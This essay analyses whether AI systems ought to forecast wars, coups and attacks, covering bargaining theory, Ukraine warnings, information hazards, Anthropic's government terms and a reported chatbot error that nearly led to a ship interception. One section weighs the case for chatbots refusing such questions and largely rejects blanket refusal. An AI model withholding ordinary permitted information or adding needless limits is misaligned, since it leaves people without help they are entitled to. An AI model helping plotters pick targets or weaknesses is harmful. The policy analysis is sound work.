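A forecast might reveal that one side could win easily, but in this model it is safer to show such a forecast to both sides than to one. Suppose it puts A's chance of winning at 90 percent. If both sides believe it, the range of possible deals moves up to between 80 and 100, and B loses most of the territory, but without a war. If only A sees the forecast and B still puts A's chance at 60 percent, A demands at least 80, B offers at most 70, and war becomes likely.

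This answer fails when the advantage is temporary. If B's new air defences arrive in June, A may prefer to attack in May, because B could take back any concession once it is stronger. If A learned of the gap from a forecast, it would be more tempted to attack. Bargaining also doesn't help civilians facing a massacre, or a president whose guards could overthrow the government tonight if they knew how easy it would be.

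Fearon's argument is also hard to apply to today's systems. A and B need a forecast of who would win and at what cost, but VIEWS, conflictforecast.org and the RAND crowd mostly forecast whether violence will happen or how many people will die. A language model could estimate the chance of victory, but if it works from public reports, it has no access to the secrets that caused the disagreement. States would also have a reason to mislead it. On forecasting war itself, *War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's account, argues that the outbreak of any particular war is partly random, and likens explaining it to explaining why a coin came up heads.

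The best evidence that openness reduces war comes from spy satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that disputes in which military action caused many casualties were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, they report that states with satellites were less likely to be attacked, even after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

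Early and Gartzke think that satellites discourage attacks because everyone knows about them. A spy who finds a weak point has to keep it secret, since the enemy would repair it, so the spy's side is tempted to use it in an attack. A satellite can still see its target after the other side learns of it. States therefore know that they will struggle to surprise their opponents, and a lasting advantage that everyone can see usually leads to concessions.

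The finding gives some support for publishing forecasts, but forecasts differ from satellite pictures. A sceptic can reject a probability more easily than a photograph of tanks at a border, because a probability is a judgement rather than evidence the sceptic can examine. Most of the satellites in the study also belonged to governments that kept the pictures to themselves, whereas published forecasts would be open to everyone. The study is also observational, so states with satellites may have been safer for some unmeasured reason.

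Early and Gartzke applied their theory to Ukraine in Good Authority a few weeks before Russia invaded in February 2022. They argued that Russia could not surprise Ukraine with a conventional invasion, and that the size of the force it would need without surprise "could give Putin pause". They did not rule out an attack, but their theory wrongly suggested that Russia would be deterred. After the invasion, they stressed other benefits of satellites, such as helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare for the next strike and documenting atrocities.

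### The public warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The months before that invasion are the best test so far of what happens when a government publishes what it expects. The United States and Britain declassified intelligence and repeatedly warned that Russia might be about to attack. These warnings were threat assessments based on far better evidence than any public forecaster has. American officials said US intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership.

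In *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) trace how the warnings developed. By October 2021 the evidence pointed to a major attack. According to briefings seen by The Washington Post in December, Russia had 70,000 troops near Ukraine, could have up to 175,000, and could launch an offensive early in 2022. Later evidence included ammunition stockpiles in Belarus and blood supplies near the border.

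The warnings were less accurate about the date. Officials thought an attack on 20 January was likely, and President Biden later told allies that it could come on 16 February. The attack came on 24 February. Anyone who had treated either earlier date as certain would have had reason to stop listening to the warnings when it passed.

Gustafson and colleagues nevertheless regard the warnings as a success. Western governments gained time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. Russia achieved some tactical surprise, but not the strategic surprise that could have allowed it to destroy much of Ukraine's army at the start. Publicizing the warnings also helped unite Western countries behind Ukraine and repaired some of the damage the Iraq war had done to the reputation of American and British intelligence.

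The former head of one company's intelligence team writes in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, that the team correctly predicted the 24 hours in which the war would start, and that managers moved staff before the invasion. Supporters of publication want everyone to be able to use forecasts this way, but these staff relied on an employer with its own analysts.

The warnings did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine or convince every ally. French military intelligence thought an attack would be too damaging for Russia and changed its mind only the evening before the invasion. The head of German foreign intelligence was in Ukraine when the war began. The Cipher Brief points out that the toughest sanctions and most of the lethal aid came only after Russian troops crossed the border.

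Fearon's account suggests one reason why publicity failed to deter Russia. US officials assessed in October that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Moscow misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight, and so did Western analysts. The published intelligence was about Russian troops, which Moscow already knew about, so more openness about Russia's plans could not have corrected the mistake.

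Ukraine's government had a different complaint about the warnings. In August 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky told Isabelle Khurshudyan, in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, that they were general phrases without details of where the troops would come from or how many there would be. He asked for weapons to stop the troops but did not get them. He also explained why he had not told people to save money and store food. He said this would have cost the economy $7 billion a month from October and driven people out of the country, so that Russia "would have taken us in three days".

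Ukraine's foreign minister said that detailed intelligence arrived only a few days before the invasion, but several US officials said they had shared it from the start, according to Babel's *How the international media covered the Russo-Ukrainian war, August 16*, a summary of Washington Post reporting.

Many Ukrainians were furious when they read the interview. Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes the writer Kateryna Babkina, who said it was a crime not to warn civilians, especially families with children, the elderly and people with limited mobility. Sevgil Musaieva, a newspaper editor, said she would not have fled, and that the $7 billion a month had to be weighed against the lives lost. Others defended the president, saying the American warnings had been all over the news. Valerii Pekar, who teaches at a Kyiv business school, wrote that anyone who read the warnings and didn't pack a rucksack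 had no right to complain.

Pekar's point is awkward for supporters of publication. The warnings were public, but many people stayed unprepared while their president played down the danger. The publicity also did economic harm, since Zelensky said that Ukrainians withdrew money throughout December, January and February. Ukraine may have suffered part of the economic damage of a warning without most of the protection.

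The $7 billion estimate of that damage is probably too high. Zelensky gave almost the same figure, $5 billion to $7 billion a month, for the economy's losses after the full-scale invasion began. He was therefore assuming that a warning would have hurt the economy about as much as the war did.

The more serious disagreement is about *e*, the share of the loss that acting averts. Zelensky was in effect claiming that *e* was negative, because a country in chaos would have fallen, making the loss greater. If so, no probability of invasion could have justified a public alarm. Russia's failure to take Kyiv, which he cited, is weak evidence for his claim because nobody knows what would have happened after a warning. Also, most of the people Babkina had in mind were not the ones who stopped the Russian army, so many of them could have left threatened towns without weakening the defence.

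Zelensky's argument does show a gap in the cost-loss rule, because the cost *C* can depend on how many other people act on the same forecast. One family that withdraws its savings and leaves has almost no effect on anyone else, but if millions do so in the same week, banks may fail and roads may jam. A government can limit *C* by moving children out of border towns first, or by stocking blood banks and digging trenches without a general alarm. A website that publishes a probability to everyone at once cannot organise any of this.

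## The case for refusing to forecast

The main argument for AI systems declining questions about future political violence is that an accurate forecast can help someone who would misuse it, and a chatbot rarely knows who is asking. No author seems to have argued in print for declining every such question. Several have argued for narrower positions, and their premises make a stronger case together than any one author's do alone.

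### Who argues for holding back

*Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023), a discussion paper for the United Nations University, comes closest to arguing for refusal. It recommends that the UN test forecasting models in a controlled setting and approve them before wide use, much as regulators do with medicines. Albrecht also warns that too much caution would deprive peacekeepers of some of the benefits, so the proposal is to delay forecasts rather than refuse them. The paper also concerns the UN's own tools, not the chatbots that the public already uses.

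Other writers want to restrict different things. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, wants norms for when researchers should withhold sensitive work, such as work on behaviour manipulation or the detection of software vulnerabilities. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, demands "an immediate and total refusal" of requests about weapons, tactics and the choice of targets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, object to using unreliable AI where the stakes are high, in a Guardian article that Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises. Their objection would not apply to reliable systems.

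*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 21 experts from universities and industry, gives the fullest list of the harms that forecasts can do. It still rejects a general refusal to forecast, concluding that giving up forecasting would not remove the risks and "would only make us blind" to them.

### Information hazards

The case for refusing to forecast is based mainly on the idea of an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

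A probability can be well supported by evidence, even though it isn't true or false in the way a blueprint is, and the better supported it is, the more useful it could be to an attacker. The political scientist Philip Schrodt made a similar point in a 2014 talk, *Comments on Forecasting Conflict*. He said that pundits had always made predictions about war, mostly no better than chance, and he found it "scary" that the new ones might be accurate.

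Bostrom divides information hazards by the way the information reaches people. Five of his types apply to forecasts. The examples below are about students who want to steal a rival university's mascot, a goat.

| Hazard | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific facts help someone do harm | A forecast puts the chance that nobody will be watching the goat's shed at 2 a.m. on Sunday at 90 percent |
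| Idea | A general idea is enough, without details | A forecast includes a 10 percent chance of theft by boat, and the students had never thought of the river |
| Attention | Known facts become more noticeable | Everyone knows that the shed has an old lock, but now a ranking of 50 mascots by risk of theft has the goat at the top |
| Template | An example invites imitation | A forecast describes a much-admired theft at another university as the closest precedent, and the students copy it |
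| Signalling | An action reveals something about whoever takes it | The university orders a daily forecast for the goat but none for its silver, which shows what it is worried about |

Attention hazards are the most relevant to forecasts built from public data. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and that a list of the most promising ones shortens the search. A ranking of governments by how easily they would fall could do this even if every fact behind it were already public.

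Refusals also carry signalling hazards. Suppose a chatbot gives its estimate of coup risk when the estimate is below 50 percent and refuses otherwise. Anyone who gets a refusal then knows that the estimate is at least 50 percent. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because they show that it is valuable. To avoid this, a chatbot would have to decide whether to refuse from the question alone. It would have to refuse questions about quiet countries as well as tense ones, so most of its refusals would not protect anyone.

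Bostrom sets out only to catalogue the harms of information, without weighing them against its benefits, so his typology alone cannot show that a forecast should stay secret.

### From a country to a weak point

Whether a forecast helps an attacker depends heavily on how specific it is. The table starts with the vaguest kind of forecast and adds one detail in each row.

| Detail | What the attacker gains | What the defender gains | What the bystander gains |
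|---|---|---|---|
| Country and month | Very little | Time to plan | Time to save money and renew passports |
| Date | Knowledge of whether others expect the attack then | Knowledge of when to be on alert | Knowledge of when to leave |
| Place | Knowledge of where troops and refugees may go | Knowledge of where to send help | Knowledge of which town to avoid |
| Target | A suggestion, if the attacker has not yet chosen | A chance to guard it | Safety for people at or near the target, nothing for others |
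| Weakness | A way to succeed | A chance to repair it | Nothing |
| Evidence behind the forecast | Knowledge of what gave the plan away, and perhaps who talked | A way to check the forecast | A reason to believe it |

Bystanders get most of what they need from a forecast's date and place. A family deciding whether to leave the capital doesn't need to know which barracks the plotters will seize first, or why the guards there would give way. That weakness is more useful to an attacker than anything above it in the table.

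The reply that a coarse probability contains little operational detail is therefore a good one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point, about a different subject, that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 percent forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. Plotters and governments both want to change the probability of a coup, so they need to know what affects it, and a bare number is of little use to the plotters. It is enough for the family, who only want to be somewhere else if a coup happens.

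GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, warns that a public prediction can reveal the point at which outsiders would intervene. If the UN sent observers to any country whose forecast risk of conflict passed 20 percent, an armed group could try to keep the violence just low enough to avoid them.

Forecasting where victims will be can endanger them. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues describe a forecast of where displaced families will gather. Aid agencies want it so they can send food, but a hostile force could use it to find the families. One expert they interviewed also worried that governments would use published forecasts to suppress protests before they began.

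The evidence behind a forecast can put the people who supply it at risk. Albrecht notes that UN analysts in conflict areas often rely on local informants, and that armed groups may attack people they suspect of talking to the UN. The danger grows if fighters know that such reports influence where peacekeepers go. A chatbot that reads only published news has no informants, but it could still help someone identify a reporter's unnamed source.

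### What attackers don't know

Attackers already know whether, when and where they intend to attack, which is an obvious objection to this argument. But they may not know whether the attack will succeed.

Coup plotters, for example, can't be sure whether other regiments will join them. Suppose a group of officers values success at 1 and would lose 3 by failing, because failure means prison or death. They should act only if their chance of success, *p*, satisfies

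*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3,

which means that *p* must be above 75 percent. If they know only the base rate of about 54 percent, they stay in their barracks. If a reliable model puts their chance this month at 80 percent, they act. The forecast is valuable to them for the same reason that a forecast of an attack is valuable to a family: it changes what they should do. Bolder officers might give up after seeing a low number, so such forecasts could raise or lower the total number of coups.

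A forecast of how other countries will respond to an attack also helps predict whether the attack will succeed. Bostrom describes how a state can deter an enemy by leaving its reaction uncertain, and suggests that the superpowers may have kept their strategies ambiguous during the Cold War partly for this reason. Suppose a small country relies on an ally that has never said whether it would fight. A convincing estimate that the ally has only a 5 percent chance of joining a war would make an invasion more attractive, even if the estimate included no date, place or target. That estimate would count as harmless under the table above, so judging forecasts only by how specific they are would miss some dangerous ones.

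An attacker may also have chosen a building without knowing how to get in, or have a grievance but no target yet. An AI system that compares possible targets and explains why one is vulnerable does part of the planning for both kinds of attacker.

Finally, a state preparing a secret operation doesn't know whether its preparations have been noticed, and a public forecast can reveal that they have. Suppose a navy is getting ready to free hostages from a hijacked ship, and a popular chatbot's estimate of the chance of a raid this week jumps from 5 to 60 percent. The navy learns that its preparations are visible, and so do the hijackers. Most people would want this operation to stay secret, even though the navy is the attacker.

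An aggressor who saw an accurate forecast of its attack might call the attack off. It might also hide its preparations better or change the date, and families who had planned around the old date would then be in more danger than before. Grok's correct date for the strike on Iran was probably luck, but an American planner who read it three days beforehand could not have ruled out a leak.

### One answer for millions of people

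A chatbot's wrong forecast about a war can mislead more people than a pundit's, because the chatbot can give the same answer to people all over the world on the same evening. Those who want more AI forecasting see this reach as an advantage. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can answer far more questions than prediction markets do, including private questions.

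People already turn to chatbots during wars. MPR News (2025) reports that the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) analysed more than 100,000 posts in which users of the social network X asked Grok about the war between Israel and Iran during its first three days in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) focuses on users who wanted Grok to check facts, so it is evidence that people rely on a chatbot in wartime, but not that they want forecasts from it.

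*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, lists "cognitive monoculture" among the system's risks. Similar AI forecasters make similar mistakes, and combining their answers can amplify those mistakes instead of cancelling them. *Save 2050* proposes rewarding forecasters whose errors differ from the others'.

Mistakes can do more harm when many people act on the same one. Suppose 1,000 families each have their own adviser, and each adviser wrongly tells the family to flee on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On average, ten families leave needlessly each day. If all 1,000 families instead rely on one model with the same error rate, they all leave needlessly on one day in 100, and none do on the other 99. The average is the same, but the roads can handle ten families leaving at once and perhaps not 1,000.

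Crowding can also make a correct forecast useless. The family in the earlier example had a threshold of 5 percent. If everyone leaves at once and the cost of leaving rises from 1 to 3, the threshold becomes

3 / (0.4 × 50) = 15 percent.

A 10 percent forecast that should have made people leave now gives them a reason to stay. In practice, the effect would be weaker, because a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next, and people use competing models.

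One company may also achieve little by refusing, since similar forecasts are public. Anyone can look up a country on conflictforecast.org, so a chatbot that refused to give a forecast for a country and a month would keep very little from an attacker. Refusing would matter more for forecasts about a single building, which the public statistical systems don't cover.

### False authority

Idean Salehyan, a political scientist, argued in Good Authority in 2013 that officials are likely to give extra weight to statistical forecasts of war because they look scientific. He asked whether an 80 percent chance that North Korea would attack the South within a year would justify striking first, or whether it would take 95 or 99 percent. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, one in five strikes launched at 80 percent would hit a country that was not going to attack. Salehyan wanted researchers to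 join debates about how governments use their forecasts, but he did not ask them to stop forecasting.

Jay Ulfelder, a forecaster of political instability, replied that this view of officials was "flat wrong". The Monkey Cage (2013) quotes him as saying that the American policy community treats statistical forecasts much as the public treats election forecasts, and that the world is nowhere near letting a single forecast determine a foreign policy decision. He argued that officials will make these decisions with or without statistics, so their expectations should be as well informed as possible.

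Ulfelder wrote before officials had chatbots. In September 2026, CNN reported that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked one that spring to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reported that the chatbot wrongly suggested nuclear smuggling. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reported that the United States nearly moved to intercept the ship. In October, Slashdot said the account had not yet been independently verified.

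If the account is accurate, it counts partly against Ulfelder's confidence, because a wrong answer apparently got much further than he would have expected. Albrecht says this can happen partly because people tend to be less critical of suggestions from automated systems, which is known as automation bias. But the chatbot was interpreting a document, not forecasting, and the interception did not go ahead.

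A precise number can also hide arbitrary choices in the data. Albrecht cites the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where staff simplified their form for recording violence and merged many separate Mayi-Mayi militias into one category. A model trained on those records could find links between attacks by unrelated groups.

A forecaster can earn authority with a good record, if there are enough events to build one. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) reports an argument by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood that American presidential elections are too rare for anyone to establish skill at forecasting them. There have been 20 since the Second World War. The Cline Center lists 880 attempted coups over roughly the same period, so coup forecasters can establish their skill much more easily than election forecasters, while someone forecasting the date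 of an American strike on Iran would find it harder. The rarity of an event is a reason for a chatbot to refuse a date for a one-off event, or to give it with very low confidence, but it is a poor reason to refuse questions about coups in general.

Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that models could express low confidence or decline to predict where they perform poorly, and that users could browse a model's past forecasts. An article from the United Nations University criticizes forecasting systems for producing "probabilities without explanation", but a full explanation may include evidence that endangers informants. A public record of past forecasts also lets people judge a system without exposing informants.

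### Panic

People can also react badly to an accurate forecast. One expert told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues about media reports that scientists expected something "terrible", with no mention of uncertainty, and thought the coverage had risked causing panic. Before Russia's invasion, Ukraine's president similarly feared that public alarm would hurt the economy.

Refusing on these grounds also withholds the warning. In the earlier example, good forecasts saved the family an average of 0.1 of a month's income per month, while a needless departure costs them a full month's income. They would therefore be better off without forecasts only if false panics drove them out more than once every ten months. If crowds raised the cost of each panic to three months' income, the threshold would be once every 30 months. So refusal makes sense where forecasts often set off stampedes and seldom identify real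 danger. Elsewhere, it would be better to state the probability clearly and explain what it means.

### Which questions to refuse

These arguments don't support refusing the whole subject. False authority and panic are mostly reasons to show uncertainty, and although scale makes both problems worse, the remedy is the same. The argument from information hazards justifies refusing only certain details: targets, weaknesses, the chance that a particular plot would succeed, evidence that could expose a source, and the likely whereabouts of people who are fleeing. A chatbot that followed this rule would still give the probability of a coup by June or of an air strike on a city this week, and most families don't need a forecast more specific than a week and a town.

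The rule would be hard to apply one question at a time. A user could ask about each of 30 days in each of 20 districts and combine the 600 answers into a detailed forecast of when and where to expect violence. The company would have to limit how much detail a user can get by combining answers, as well as what each answer contains.

Answers to conditional questions can also help people plan violence. *Save 2050* recommends stating forecasts as conditional probabilities, to reduce the risk that a pessimistic forecast fulfils itself. An answer to "How likely is war if the talks fail?" is useful to almost everyone, but an answer to "How likely is a coup to succeed if the president is abroad?" would help plotters choose when to act. It would also help the president's guards decide when to be most careful, but under this rule they would be refused too.

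## The case for giving forecasts only to selected recipients

A forecast of which barracks is most likely to revolt next month would help both the president's guards and the plotters. The obvious compromise is to tell only the guards. Supporters of this position would give the details to people who can prevent an attack or get others out of its way, and give the public a coarse figure or nothing. Governments have long handled their own intelligence this way, and Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach for Claude.

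Suppose bystanders would save *B* if they saw the details of a forecast, and an attacker who saw them could do extra harm *H*. The guards get the details either way. Publishing them is then worth *B* − *H*. If the forecaster tells only the guards, bystanders save nothing, and the attacker sees the details only if someone leaks them. With a probability *k* of a leak, secrecy is worth −*kH*. It is the better choice when

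*B* < (1 − *k*)*H*.

Suppose *B* is 2, *H* is 10, and each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking to the attacker. With ten recipients, *k* is about 10 percent and the right-hand side is 9, well above *B*, so secrecy is better. With 200 recipients, *k* is 87 percent and the right-hand side falls to 1.3, below *B*. The attacker will probably see the details anyway, so the public might as well see them too. If the recipient is the attacker, *k* is 100 percent, and secrecy only hurts the bystanders.

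Some chatbot users are hostile. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, mentions a case from September 2026 in which someone linked to Iran used Claude to build targeting material on the US Navy from public sources. The material included ships' transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images. This was tracking rather than forecasting, but the same user would presumably also have wanted a forecast of where the ships would be the following week.

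### Anthropic's exception for government agencies

In June 2024 Anthropic made two of its models available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's usual rules that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. The examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and "providing warning in advance of ..." so that diplomats would have a chance to stop them.

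Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exception applied only to models at the second of the company's AI safety levels, which rise with a model's potential danger.

This is a mild form of selective access. The agencies were allowed to use Claude for intelligence work, but Anthropic did not forbid others from asking it about wars. In February 2026, a newspaper could still get scenarios and a predicted weekend from Claude.

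The terms have changed since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its rules for national security customers but kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept that wording on 26 February.

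Anthropic and the Department of War never disagreed about using AI for advance warning. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and objected only to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department nevertheless declared Claude a supply chain risk in March and ordered its removal within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

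The courts have since split over the government's measures. In August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. In October, Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree.

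For now, the department and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems. The ban covers the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are part of the department and among the agencies most likely to notice another country preparing for war. The CIA and the State Department are outside the department and can still sign contracts. Anthropic's current usage policy allows the company to tailor restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. That clause does not mention intelligence or advance warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 exception still applies in its original form.

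The dispute also shows how little control a supplier has after choosing its recipients. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a supplier's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. A company that tried to limit how a ministry used its forecasts could expect to hear the same argument.

### The American duty to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, signed in July 2015, already requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victim, or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim, when they have "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The rule covers foreigners as well as Americans, and the target can be a building, a business or a location, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015).

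According to the District Sentinel, a news cooperative in Washington, agencies can waive the duty if the threat arises because the victim is taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict, or if they suspect the victim of being a terrorist, assassin or drug trafficker. They can also stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources or methods. This last waiver matters most for terrorist plots, since agencies often learn of them from an informant or an intercepted call.

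The directive still appears to be in force. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists listed it without marking it as withdrawn. Congress has also built on it with a law requiring agencies to involve the FBI when the person in danger is an American inside the United States. The text in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374* singles out Iranian plots against former senior officials.

The United States has applied its duty-to-warn policy even to a hostile government. On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, a general whom the United States had killed four years earlier. Islamic State claimed the attack. Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had privately warned Iran beforehand. American officials confirmed this, citing the duty to warn, and said the warning was early enough and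 specific enough about the location that it could have been useful.

On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts". It advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city. The White House then said it had also passed the information to the Russian authorities under the duty to warn. American officials told The Washington Post that they had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. The head of Russia's security service said the information had been general.

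Neither warning prevented the attack, but failures are easier to find than successes because a prevented attack gets less news coverage. One success became public in December 2017, when President Putin phoned President Trump to thank him for CIA information that, according to the Kremlin, had helped to stop a bombing in St Petersburg.

The directive is a useful model for deciding whom to tell, but few AI forecasts would trigger it. A 28 percent chance of a coup somewhere in Africa, for example, is neither specific nor evidence of an impending threat to particular people. The directive also binds only intelligence agencies, so an AI company whose model detected a threat to a concert hall would not be required under it to tell the owners.

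It is also hard to find out whether agencies fulfil their duty to warn. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued for records of any warning to him. Four agencies released documents about the directive but refused to confirm or deny having any records about Khashoggi, according to the institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*. When a forecast is published, it is clear who could have seen it.

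### Do officials check what they receive?

Supporters of selective access expect trained officials to treat a chatbot's answer more sceptically than the public would. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes a case in which officials very nearly failed to do so. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that centred on a Chinese ship a chatbot had linked to nuclear smuggling.

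Schuler gives the steps of CNN's account:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
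4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

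This was a false threat assessment, not a forecast. It is still relevant, because the same officials would receive forecasts through the same channels.

The officials' check worked, but it came after the aircraft had taken off. The third step seems to have caused much of the harm. Readers may doubt a reply they can see came from a chatbot, but the finished report looked like any other intelligence product. CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information from AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all of this happened "under direct human supervision".

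A forecast would be harder to check than the cargo. Officials can go back to a manifest, but they have no present fact against which to check "a 30 percent chance of an attack this month". They can only examine the forecaster's inputs, reasoning and past record. On the other hand, a probability might have made them check sooner, because an officer who read that there was a 20 percent chance of nuclear parts on board would have had an obvious reason to look at the evidence before launching aircraft.

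Secrecy also meant that fewer people could catch the error. The shipping company and the port that loaded the vessel presumably knew what was on it, but neither could correct a classified report. A public accusation would have brought a denial within hours, though it could also have caused a diplomatic crisis.

There is some evidence of similar failures elsewhere. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. It quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, as saying that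 a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. These cases show that officials sometimes don't check in time, but not how often, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports turned out to be right.

### When the recipient is the danger

Governments commit a great deal of political violence, so a forecast given only to the government may go to the perpetrator. In January 1994, three months before the Rwandan genocide began, an informant told UN peacekeepers in the country that a militia was hiding weapons and preparing to kill Tutsi. UN headquarters told the peacekeepers' commander to take the matter to President Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia.

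The choice of recipient has to depend on the event, because forecasters cannot simply sort governments into safe and unsafe ones. Each forecast should go to someone who wants to prevent that particular attack. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that a UN mission had found grounds to believe that Tehran had committed crimes against humanity, and that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Yet Tehran was a sensible recipient for a warning about Islamic State, because it also wanted the mourners in Kerman to live, but it would be a terrible recipient for a forecast of where Iranians will protest next week.

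Selective sharing is hardest to justify for forecasts of unrest. A government could respond to one by sending mediators or lowering the price of bread, but it could also arrest the organisers the night before or close the roads into a town where nothing has happened yet. One expert told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues that governments might use published forecasts to suppress protests early. A private forecast would be worse for the protesters, because they would not know that the government expected them.

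Coup forecasts could lead to purges in a similar way. Suppose a country has 100 garrisons, two of which would join a coup. A model flags both, plus 5 percent of the loyal ones, so the president gets a list of seven garrisons, five of them loyal. If he arrests all seven commanders, he stops the coup but punishes five loyal commanders, and he may give other officers a reason to start another. Low forecasts are also useful to a president who wants to get rid of a popular general but fears that the army would react with a coup, because he can wait for a month when the risk is low.

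A government can also use forecasts to plan an attack. Two days before the United States struck Iran, Amodei wrote that the Department of War and other national security agencies were using Claude for operational planning as well as intelligence analysis. His statement does not connect Claude with that strike, but the timing shows that a government warned of another country's attack may be preparing its own. Diplomats can use an estimate of when an enemy's forces will be ready to move to judge how long they have to negotiate, but generals can use the same estimate to decide when to strike first.

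Giving a forecast to only one side can cause a war that publishing it would prevent. In the earlier bargaining example, war became likely when only the stronger state knew how strong it was.

Supporters can reply that governments will get forecasts anyway. A rich state can build its own system, and a company that turns it away gives up any say in how officials use forecasts. This is a good argument for contracts with conditions, provided the company can enforce them. Limiting a government to lawful uses would do little to prevent repression, since a dictatorship can make it legal to arrest protesters. The conditions would have to name the forbidden uses, such as identifying protest organisers or choosing the time of an attack. The dispute over Claude suggests that even an elected government may reject a supplier's list of forbidden uses.

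### Designs between secrecy and publication

Few people would have to choose between telling one ministry everything and telling the world everything. A forecaster could give each group the details that it can use to protect people:

| Recipient | What it would receive | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Chance of violence in a province this month | Save money, renew passports, plan | Often too vague to act on |
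| Vetted aid agencies | Town and week | Position food, move staff, help people leave | Leaks, or pressure from the host government |
| Whoever guards the target | Building and weakness | Add guards, repair the weakness | May be the attacker |
| Outside auditors | Every past forecast | Score the system | Too late to help anyone |

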